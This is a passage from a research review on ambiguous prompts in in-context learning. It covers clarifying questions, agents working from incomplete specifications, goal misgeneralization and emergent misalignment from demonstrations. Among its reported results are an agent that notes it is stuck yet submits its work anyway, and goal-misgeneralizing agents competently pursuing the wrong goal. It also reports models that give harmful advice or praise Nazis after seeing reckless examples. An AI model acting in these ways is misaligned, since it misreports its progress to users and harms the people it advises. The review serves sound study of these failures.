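Li and colleagues found that the demonstrations had more influence than the user's description of the theory on Qwen3 models that had received only basic pretraining. Their main measure was the share of answers matching the real rule among all answers that matched either the real or the false rule. This share was 24% to 28% for most of these models. Removing the description raised it by 7.5 percentage points on average, removing the demonstrations raised it by 29.8, and removing both raised it by 43.8.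 With both removed, about three in ten of these answers still matched the false rule, so misleading context doesn't explain every error.

Larger models were no better at resisting the false rules. Accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 72% for the one with 14 billion. But the share of real answers stayed at about 28% up to 8 billion parameters and was 24% at 14 billion.

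Training models to learn better from demonstrations can make them follow false rules more often. One such method, Symbol Tuning, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to rely on the examples. Symbol Tuning lowered the share of real answers from 27.5% to 9.8% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Li and colleagues instead propose training on pairs of matched prompts. The demonstrated rule applies to the query in one prompt, while the wording of the other implies that it does not, for example by describing the rule as private or not yet in use. This training raised the share of real answers to 34% in the same model and also improved its ordinary in-context learning, but it barely changed the share in a 4-billion-parameter model.

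### Copying the demonstration or learning the rule

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that operate computers and simulated robots. Each of the 160 tasks has a goal and three versions of a rule for reaching it. For instance, the goal might be to send three customers their notification messages, with a rule that every word must start with a capital letter. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it. Many of the rules are deliberately arbitrary. Without the rule, agents succeeded on at most 8% of computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

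A video can fit both "apply this rule" and "repeat these actions", an ambiguity that text does not have. If the agent then faces the same situation as in the video, it succeeds under either reading. Liu and colleagues told the two readings apart by giving the agent new material, such as a different set of songs to rename.

On 13 computer tasks, the four weaker agents succeeded 84.6% of the time in the situation from the video but only 46.2% with new material. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the original situation and averaged 88% with new material. Success with text rules hardly changed for the six agents as a group. The weaker agents had apparently often copied the actions in the video without learning the rule.

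Across all 110 computer tasks, the two strongest agents did about as well with video as with text, and the other four scored an average of 6.1 points higher with text. Text had the largest advantage for rules that the final result doesn't show, such as which steps to take. Video was slightly better for formatting rules, where a viewer can see exactly what the result should look like.

Testing an agent on all three versions of each rule shows whether it follows instructions or its own habits, since a fixed habit can satisfy only one version. With video, GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of 37 computer tasks under the first version, 18 under the second and 28 under the third. It solved 14 under all three, which is most of the tasks it solved under either of the first two versions. This overlap is hard to explain by a fixed habit.

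Some rules were still easier to follow than others. In the sliding-tile game 2048, agents did much better when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how well each rule agrees with the game's usual aims. Failures rarely came from misunderstanding the rules. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules correctly before acting, but succeeded on only 57.7% of the matching runs. An agent may fall back on a habit despite knowing the rule, or the rule may be harder to carry out.

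### A question about crows

The choice between readings can also depend on demonstrations unrelated to the query. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian language model, describes a case from the model's development in which the training data included a Russian question about crows and eggs. The question's first word can mean "how many" or "how long", and the answer in the data was that a crow lays four to six eggs.

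The developers then asked the model a similar question. They meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs, but their wording was closer to "How long do crows lay eggs for?"

| Demonstrations before the question | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| None | The number of eggs |
| One, giving the year of Pushkin's birth | The breeding season |
| Two short questions with answers | An incubation period of 18–19 days |

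The first answer matches the training example. The demonstration about Pushkin contains a date, which may have made the model more likely to answer with a time of year. Neither that demonstration nor the second prompt contains any information about crows. From the user's point of view, the demonstrations changed the answer but did not make the question clearer.

Something similar happened with questions about people's ages. The training data often added dates to the answer. For example, the answer for the film-maker Tarkovsky included his age, 54, and when he was born and died. When a demonstration gave Pushkin's year of birth, the model also gave years of birth when asked the ages of other dead writers, but it still gave ages for living writers. When the demonstrations contained no dates, it gave ages for both groups.

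Yandex rewrote the question-and-answer data in more varied styles and contexts and retrained the model. The effects no longer appeared on these examples, though there were only a few.

### Where the preferences come from

The most direct explanation is that models prefer tasks that were common in training. The Yandex examples support this because the unwanted answers resembled particular training examples, and rewriting the data removed them. But the rewriting also made the data more varied, so repeated wording may have mattered as much as the frequency of the task. The evidence for GPT-3 is weaker. Reviews are usually about whether something is good and seldom about how the review itself ends, which would fit a preference for sentiment. Si and colleagues did not test this against the training data, and they say they cannot yet explain how the preferences arise.

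A model may also prefer the simplest task, but which task is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. A program that checks for an exclamation mark is much shorter than one that recognises a positive review, so a preference for short programs would favour punctuation, but both GPT-3 models preferred sentiment. A language model may already represent sentiment as a single concept, in which case the sentiment rule is simple for the model. As with Goodman's "green" and "grue", which rule is simpler depends on which concepts are basic. Unless researchers measure a model's basic concepts separately from its preferences, they can call whichever rule it prefers the simple one.

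The evidence that later training changes preferences is stronger, because some experiments altered only the training. Fine-tuning on AmbiBench prompts helped only when the examples were ambiguous. Li and colleagues gave the same base models different kinds of further training, keeping the underlying tasks and amount of training the same. The models moved towards the demonstrated rule or away from it, depending on the kind of training. The contrast between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 also suggests that later training changes preferences, but those models differed in their pretraining data too.

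Label words work differently because they are part of the prompt and give the model evidence about the task, much as an instruction does. In one test by Si and colleagues, the labels could stand for the answer to a yes-or-no question or for whether the question began with a form of "be" or "do". Changing the labels from "1" and "0" to "be" and "do", with a short cue that mentioned the question word, raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the opening word from 20.3% to 99.9%. When an instruction described the same rule in a full sentence instead, the share was 16.5%. A user who chooses familiar label words can settle the task without meaning to. This helps if the words have their usual meaning but causes trouble if they don't, as experiments with flipped labels show.

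### When a preference should give way

A preference for one task is useful when it matches what most users want. Suppose that users send a model labelled reviews that fit two tasks, and that 95% of them want sentiment classification and 5% want the other task. A model that always chose sentiment would pick the wrong task for 5% of users, while a model that chose between the two at random would pick the wrong task for half of all users.

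If 95% of users want the default rule, the other 5% need a way to correct the model. The prior odds against their rule are 19 to 1. With 5% label noise, one demonstration that fits their rule but not the default shifts the odds by a factor of 19, which would make the two rules equally likely. A second would make the odds 19 to 1 in favour of their rule. The default would therefore save most users the effort of separating the tasks, and the rest would need to give two such demonstrations.

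text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment over review source was reasonable because the model switched to source when given examples that distinguished the two tasks, an instruction or new label words. But neither eight examples nor a plain instruction reliably changed its preference for sentiment over punctuation, so that preference overrode what the user asked for.

A model can also follow a prompt's rule too readily. A student who has misunderstood force is better off if the model answers 8 newtons, or at least points out the error, while a game designer with invented physics needs the answer 24. Making the model's preference for established facts stronger or weaker would help one of these users and hurt the other. Li and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by training the model to use wording that shows whether the rule applies.

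Sometimes the problem is that a model has no clear preference between tasks. In toxicity tests by Si and colleagues, some prompts used demonstrations in which every toxic comment mentioned one religious group and every harmless comment mentioned another. On inputs where the two tasks gave different answers, 58% of text-davinci-002's answers followed the religion rather than the toxicity. An instruction to judge toxicity lowered that share only to 43.5%, while an instruction to go by religion raised it to 90.6%. The model was evidently better at detecting which group a comment mentioned than at judging whether it was toxic. A moderator who happened to choose such examples could create a filter that removes comments for mentioning a religion.

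## Noticing ambiguity and asking about it

A model that prefers one reading can still avoid a mistake by asking the user which one they meant. That takes four abilities, and a model may have some of them without the others. In the coffee example, one demonstration fits both "write the words containing the letter t" and "write the three-letter words". The model would have to:

- keep both rules in play instead of settling on one;
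- recognise that the prompt doesn't decide between them;
- judge whether the difference matters, which it does for "The train was late" but not for "The tea is hot";
- ask a question whose answer picks out one rule.

A model cannot tell whether a problem is ambiguous from its confidence alone. As Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, a model can be uncertain about a clear problem because the problem is hard. It can also be confident about an ambiguous one, as text-davinci-002 was when it interpreted almost every set of review labels as sentiment labels.

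### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a model gives one task a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the two require different answers. Its best guess is wrong 30% of the time. If a wrong answer costs the user L, guessing costs 0.3 × L on average. A question that settles the matter costs c, the user's trouble in answering it. Asking is therefore better when

c < 0.3 × L

If answering the question takes one minute, asking it is worthwhile when a wrong guess would waste more than about three minutes and twenty seconds. With more than two tasks, the 0.3 becomes one minus the largest weight, which is the measure of ambiguity from earlier sections. If the tasks all give the same answer to the query, asking has no benefit.

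A user's reply does not always match what they want. If it matches only 80% of the time, a model that follows it is wrong 20% of the time instead of 30%, so the question is worth asking only when c is below 0.1 × L. If it matches only 70% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the model would be right just as often by guessing.

One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants some old files deleted and a 30% chance that they want them archived. Deleting files the user wanted to keep does 100 units of harm, while archiving files they wanted gone does 1. The expected harm is 30 for deleting and 0.7 for archiving, so the model should archive even though the user more likely wants the files deleted. Asking the user first could then reduce the expected harm by at most 0.7.

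### Choosing the question

Expected information gain is how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the task, on average. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each task's probability. Four equally likely tasks have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that splits them into two pairs always leaves two tasks, or 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one task from the other three leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the rest of the time. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.

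Asking the user to choose from all four would gain the full 2 bits, but the user would have to read and compare four descriptions. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore score a question by its expected information gain minus the effort of answering it.

A less informative question can be more useful. Suppose three of the four tasks require the same answer to the current query and the fourth requires a different one. If the model guesses the majority answer, it is wrong 25% of the time. Asking "Is it the fourth task?" gains only 0.81 bits but removes every error. A question that splits the tasks evenly gains 1 bit, but half the time it leaves the fourth task paired with one of the others, and the model must then guess between two answers, so the error rate is still 25%. The even split would help only if the model could ask again or had other queries to answer.

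Kobalczyk and colleagues had models choose questions in four steps:

1. Generate a varied set of solutions that meet the stated requirements.
2. Generate several possible questions.
3. Work out the answer to each question for each solution.
4. Ask the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this method on a guessing game with 15 hidden animals and ten yes-or-no questions. In each round, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and chose among five questions. This worked better than asking the model directly for a good question or having it pick the best of five by its own judgement. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did significantly worse than treating them as equally likely, which they attribute to the model's bias towards certain animals. The method also improved accuracy on 48 programming problems,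 where the model asked what the program should do in a particular case.

The advantage was smaller with GPT-4o mini than with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so stronger models may need less of this help. The method also doesn't determine whether a model should ask or when it should stop.

### Questions put to people

Those experiments used simulated users, but in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question real people, 388 across all methods. The topics were which articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Their stated aim was to minimise a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's disagreement with the user.

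People spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or labelling examples, or wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. Its questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the result for moral judgements was inconclusive. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

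Questions about specific cases can reveal preferences that a general description misses. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On that topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information about the user, although this could have been chance.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

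GPT-4 asked those questions because the researchers told it to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask on their own. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real Google searches. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

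Ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 generations first responded to each question. Another model checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification. In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The first three columns of figures below show results without passages.

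| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

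Most models judged well over half of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but none asked about more than 5% of them or refused to answer more than 2%. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but fail to show it.

The second column weakens the first half of that conclusion. GPT-4.1 also judged more than half of the clear questions to be ambiguous, and Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. Averaging each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions gives a best score without passages of about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could recognise ambiguity to some extent, but much less than the first column suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

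The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made requests for clarification even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions without passages and on two with them. GPT-4o became less likely to judge any question ambiguous, which improved its judgements of clear questions but lowered its detection of ambiguous ones from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. A passage about the 1982 film provides an answer to "Who played Annie?", but it can't show which film the user meant.

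The study may also understate how often the models revealed an ambiguity. It would have counted a response that named all three actresses as a plain answer, even though that response would have addressed the ambiguity.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

A wrong guess usually wastes more work when an agent is about to spend hours writing software. According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), most real coding sessions begin with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction, while standard tests specify the goal in full.

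In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of software problems, and a second model that had the full report played the user. Agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it. When they were required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

In another experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt mentioned this option, and a stronger one described questions as critical to success.

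| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 more discriminating. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, and it had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder.

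Some gaps become apparent only after work begins. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps. A database task might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could get the missing detail from a simulated human, but only by asking about it specifically. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request.

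Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when it was given all the details, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4's score fell from 86% to 17%. On software tasks, neither model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The scores are low partly because failing to ask about one missing detail was enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four missing details would ask about all four only 41% of the time.

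Newer models do much better when the instructions tell them to ask first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, choosing when to stop, and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% after asking questions, the highest of the nine models.

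Even among requirements that the client had fully explained, agents described 3% to 6% wrongly, depending on the model. Because the instructions required agents to ask for clarification, these results don't show how often current models would ask unprompted.

### Why models answer instead of asking

One explanation is that training rewards immediate answers. Developers often train models on people's rankings of possible replies, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that these rankings put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Suppose ten people rank replies to an ambiguous request, and seven of them have the same reading in mind. A question would let the model satisfy all ten with its next message, but people rank the replies before that message, when only a direct answer for the common reading has satisfied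 anyone. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) adds that people may consider even a wrong attempt more helpful than a question.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by simulating the user's reply and the model's next answer before ranking the options. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, they ranked the direct answer higher, so the model wasn't rewarded for needless questions. On three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored 4% to 5% higher than ordinary rankings at giving different users the answers they expected, and it made decisions about when to ask 3% more accurate. The results show that the way people rank replies can affect whether models ask, but not how much it explains the behaviour of commercial models. *STaR-GATE* (2024) supports this by citing a study by Shaikh and others that linked training on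 ranked replies to fewer follow-up questions.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by directly rewarding it for asking questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so what it learned was not specific to one kind of task.

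Tests that allow only one reply create a similar incentive. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a question, a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two possible tasks has an expected score of 0.7 if it guesses the likelier one and 0 if it asks. When a test specifies everything, a willingness to ask can't raise the score. However, these experiments don't measure how much such incentives have shaped the models.

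Sometimes answering at once is the better choice. In a chat about film trivia, a wrong guess may add only one message to the conversation, as would a clarifying question. L and c are then equal, so asking can never be better than guessing. That could justify many of the direct answers in *Knowing but Not Showing*, but not the failures to ask in HiL-Bench, where the simulated human was always available and not asking meant failure.

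Failure to notice missing information explains part of the HiL-Bench results. The GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs without detecting that they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but continued anyway. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, its reasoning stated that it was stuck, yet it still submitted its work. Better detection would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed to act on what it detected.

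### When asking does harm

If models asked whenever they judged a prompt ambiguous, they would often interrupt users unnecessarily. If one prompt in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 would ask about 54% of all prompts at the rates in Su and Cardie's test, and 86% of its questions would be about clear prompts. With the same share of ambiguous prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 11% of all prompts at its rates with the strong prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, and a quarter of its questions would be unnecessary.

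Trinh and colleagues penalise both silence and excess with a score called Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have a precision of 8% and an F1 score of only 14.5%. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes models for each extra turn. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it took so many turns.

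Extra questions may not improve the result. In Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig's *Asking What Matters* (2026), success on software problems levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of questions a user could answer fell. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about details that affect success and users are likely to know, such as an error message. They compared it with larger models on 250 problems, with the same agent attempting the problems each time.

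| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed (full report) | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is only three problems, but it asked about two fewer questions per problem. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions on average, but the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than with no questions.

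### Alternatives to asking

A model can also state its assumption so the user can correct it, or give an answer for each reading. The best choice depends mostly on how long the work would take to redo. The table uses made-up amounts of the user's time, in minutes, for a prompt whose two readings have weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Response | Short factual question | Long coding job |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 120 = 36 |
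| Guess and state the assumption | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |
| Cover both readings | 0.25 | 30 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

For the factual question, an unnoticed error wastes 20 minutes, but a user who sees the assumption can correct it in one minute. Stating the assumption or giving both answers therefore takes less time than asking. For the coding job, a user who learns of the wrong assumption at the end still has to wait for the work to be redone, and checking two complete programs takes half an hour, so asking first takes much less time. Stating an assumption also helps only if the user reads it, and they may miss it in a long report of finished work.

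Sometimes the model can find the answer without asking the user. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some that the code could have answered. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used demonstrations to interpret vague instructions to a robot. If a user says "Stay away" and demonstrates a path that curves around a laptop, the robot should probably avoid the laptop. When the path avoids several objects, the system keeps every interpretation that fits.

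A reversible first step, such as archiving files instead of deleting them, reduces the harm from a wrong guess, but only if the user notices the mistake while it can still be undone. On a long job, an agent can also ask its question and start on the parts that every interpretation of the request requires while it waits for the reply.

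## From an ambiguous prompt to the wrong goal

A model that doesn't ask which task the user meant has to choose one, and it may competently perform the wrong one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, on new inputs, a goal that fitted the examples but was not the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, so following the partner earned the same rewards as finding the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it kept following the partner despite repeated penalties that it could observe. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

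When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which was incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system's behaviour fits a task other than the intended one and the system could do the intended task after a little tuning, such as a better prompt. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally. The definition also excludes cases where the feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing.

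The distinction matters because making an agent more capable, the usual remedy for incompetence, can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a separate reward estimate. Improving the world model makes the agent's plans more effective, so if the reward estimate is biased, the agent gets better at reaching the wrong outcome.

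### An argument in four premises

The results of earlier sections combine into an argument for how an ambiguous prompt can lead to goal misgeneralization:

1. The prompt fits both the intended task and a rival task.
2. The model's prior favours the rival.
3. The model is competent at the rival.
4. A separating input arrives.

Demonstrations that are equally probable under the intended task and a rival task leave the prior odds unchanged. A model whose prior favors the rival will therefore still favor it when an input arrives on which the two tasks require different outputs, and will competently do the wrong task. This assumes that the model acts on the more probable task instead of asking the user or choosing an action that is safe under both. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also able to do the intended task.

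OpenAI's text-davinci-002 met these conditions with the film and restaurant reviews. It tended to sort them by sentiment rather than source, but it could sort by source when the prompt singled out that rule.

A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows how the wrong goal can still fit the evidence. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night.

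| | Flight Alice chose | Flights she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 4, one stop, night; cost 8, one stop, day |
| Second choice | Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 5, one stop, night; cost 7, one stop, day |

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight, so she dislikes all three. The assistant finds weights of 1, −5 and 2, so it favors high prices and night flights. Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flights Alice chose, because each time she took the only non-stop flight. If she then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9, her weights give scores of −5 and −12, but the assistant's give 5 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight.

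Nothing in this example made the wrong weights likely. The assistant searched for any weights that fitted and happened to find these. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result that likewise shows a wrong goal is possible without showing that it is likely. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both under every condition used in training. In such an environment, a training method that could produce any system fully capable under the training conditions could produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions, even if all the feedback was correct.

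In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. A model trained on those labels could learn to predict whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These goals lead to different predictions only when code has bugs that the engineer would miss. The theorem implies that the model may learn the wrong goal. To conclude that it probably will, researchers have to establish a claim about the prior by experiment.

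Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. If one query in a hundred distinguishes the tasks, a test of 100 random queries has a 37% chance of containing no such query. If the test queries come from the same source as the demonstrations, the test may never contain one.

### Gopher's unnecessary question

Shah and colleagues also looked for goal misgeneralization in Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They prompted it with ten dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown, then gives the answer. Every expression in these dialogues had two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

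Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there was at least one unknown. When there were none, it still tended to ask a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user answered 6, gave the correct total of 8. The table compares its typical number of questions with the number each of three rules requires.

| Unknowns | Ask about each unknown | Always ask two questions | Ask at least once | Gopher |
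|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three rules fit the ten dialogues, but they lead to different behavior on the new expressions. Gopher was not copying the dialogues whole, because it did not ask two questions every time. Shah and colleagues conclude that its goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering.

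Gopher may instead have copied the opening of the computer's first reply, which began with "What's" in every dialogue, and then gone back to the intended rule. This explanation predicts exactly the same numbers as "ask at least once" but attributes less to the model. The two explanations are compatible under the researchers' definition, which requires only that behaviour fit a goal, whatever produces it. But they predict different behaviour on other prompts. Wording the first question differently in each dialogue should weaken the habit if Gopher was copying the opening words, but should matter little if it had learned to consult the user first.

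The experiment also departs from the four premises. The prompt began with an instruction stating that the computer handles expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the value once it knows all of them. Read literally, the instruction rules out asking about the number 6. Only the demonstrations were ambiguous, and they outweighed the instruction. The original GPT-3 also did no better on average when an instruction stated the rule, so this may have been a common weakness of models at the time.

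Gopher's competence was uneven too. It reliably carried on the dialogue, but in one published transcript it gave −4 as the value of 6 + u with u = −4, when the correct answer is 2.

Later models have mostly had the opposite problem of asking too few questions, as in *Ambig-SWE*. However, the weaker agents in *ICLWorld* still often copied a demonstration without learning its rule.

### Bad advice as evidence of character

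Demonstrations can also be ambiguous about what kind of assistant is giving the answers. This concern comes from work on fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues reported that prompts can have a similar effect without changing the weights. When a prompt contained narrow harmful examples, models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first made the misalignment worse.

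Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether harmful text by itself is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They gave the model eight pieces of bad advice, about either money or extreme sports. In one version, the advice appeared as the assistant's own answers, as in ordinary demonstrations, and in the other it appeared as documents to consult. They then asked 64 other questions and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the difference in the share of misaligned answers between the two versions. Some tests used false beliefs instead of bad advice.

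| Model | Demonstrations minus documents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0 (money), 31.6 (sports), 16.4 (false beliefs) |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 (money), 12.5 (false beliefs) |
| Kimi K2.5 | A weaker effect, with false beliefs |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | No effect |

With Gemini, the documents produced misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 35 that did not. The demonstrations about money still led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. In response to a question about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, Gemini recommended cutting off all support with the demonstrations in its prompt, but gave sensible advice with the documents.

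Bayes' rule gives a natural explanation. Suppose the assistant in the prompt could be careful, reckless about money only, or reckless about everything. With the 5% noise of the duck and bear example, eight reckless answers about money count against "careful" by about 17 billion to 1. They don't separate the other two possibilities, so the odds between those two stay at their prior value. If "reckless about money only" is twice as probable as "reckless about everything" beforehand, the broader character ends up with a probability of about one third. The question about loneliness is a separating input, because the two characters would tend to answer it differently. When the same eight answers appear as documents written by someone else, they are equally probable whatever the assistant is like, so the odds don't change.

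The experiment can't show whether a misalignment rate near 30% comes from that kind of uncertainty or from a model that had settled on a reckless character who gives bad advice only some of the time.

Other results in the study fit the idea that the effect depends on whom the examples describe. Gemini's answers stayed aligned when the prompt labelled the bad answers as examples of what not to do. When the researchers asked it to continue in the style of the documents, 54.3% of its answers were misaligned, but the same request with safe documents of matching length produced no misaligned answers. Asked to continue the pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared in the assistant's earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time when it appeared as the output of a software tool, which is poor evidence of an assistant's character. Gemini, however, responded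 about equally to both.

The effect of adding examples fits this account less well. With Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples, and it shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Under the three-way comparison above, adding reckless answers to the prompt could never make a careful assistant more probable. To explain the refusals, the account would need to include another possibility, perhaps that someone is trying to manipulate the model.

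Liu and colleagues add that plain instruction following would produce much the same pattern, because following an example does harm only when the example is harmful. They also looked for an internal cause by steering the model's activations, but did not find one. Inference about character is therefore a plausible description of the behaviour but not an established mechanism. It also doesn't explain by itself why three of the models showed no effect. Those models may have a much stronger prior for a careful assistant, or they may not treat examples in a prompt as evidence about themselves.

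### How far the analogy with training goes

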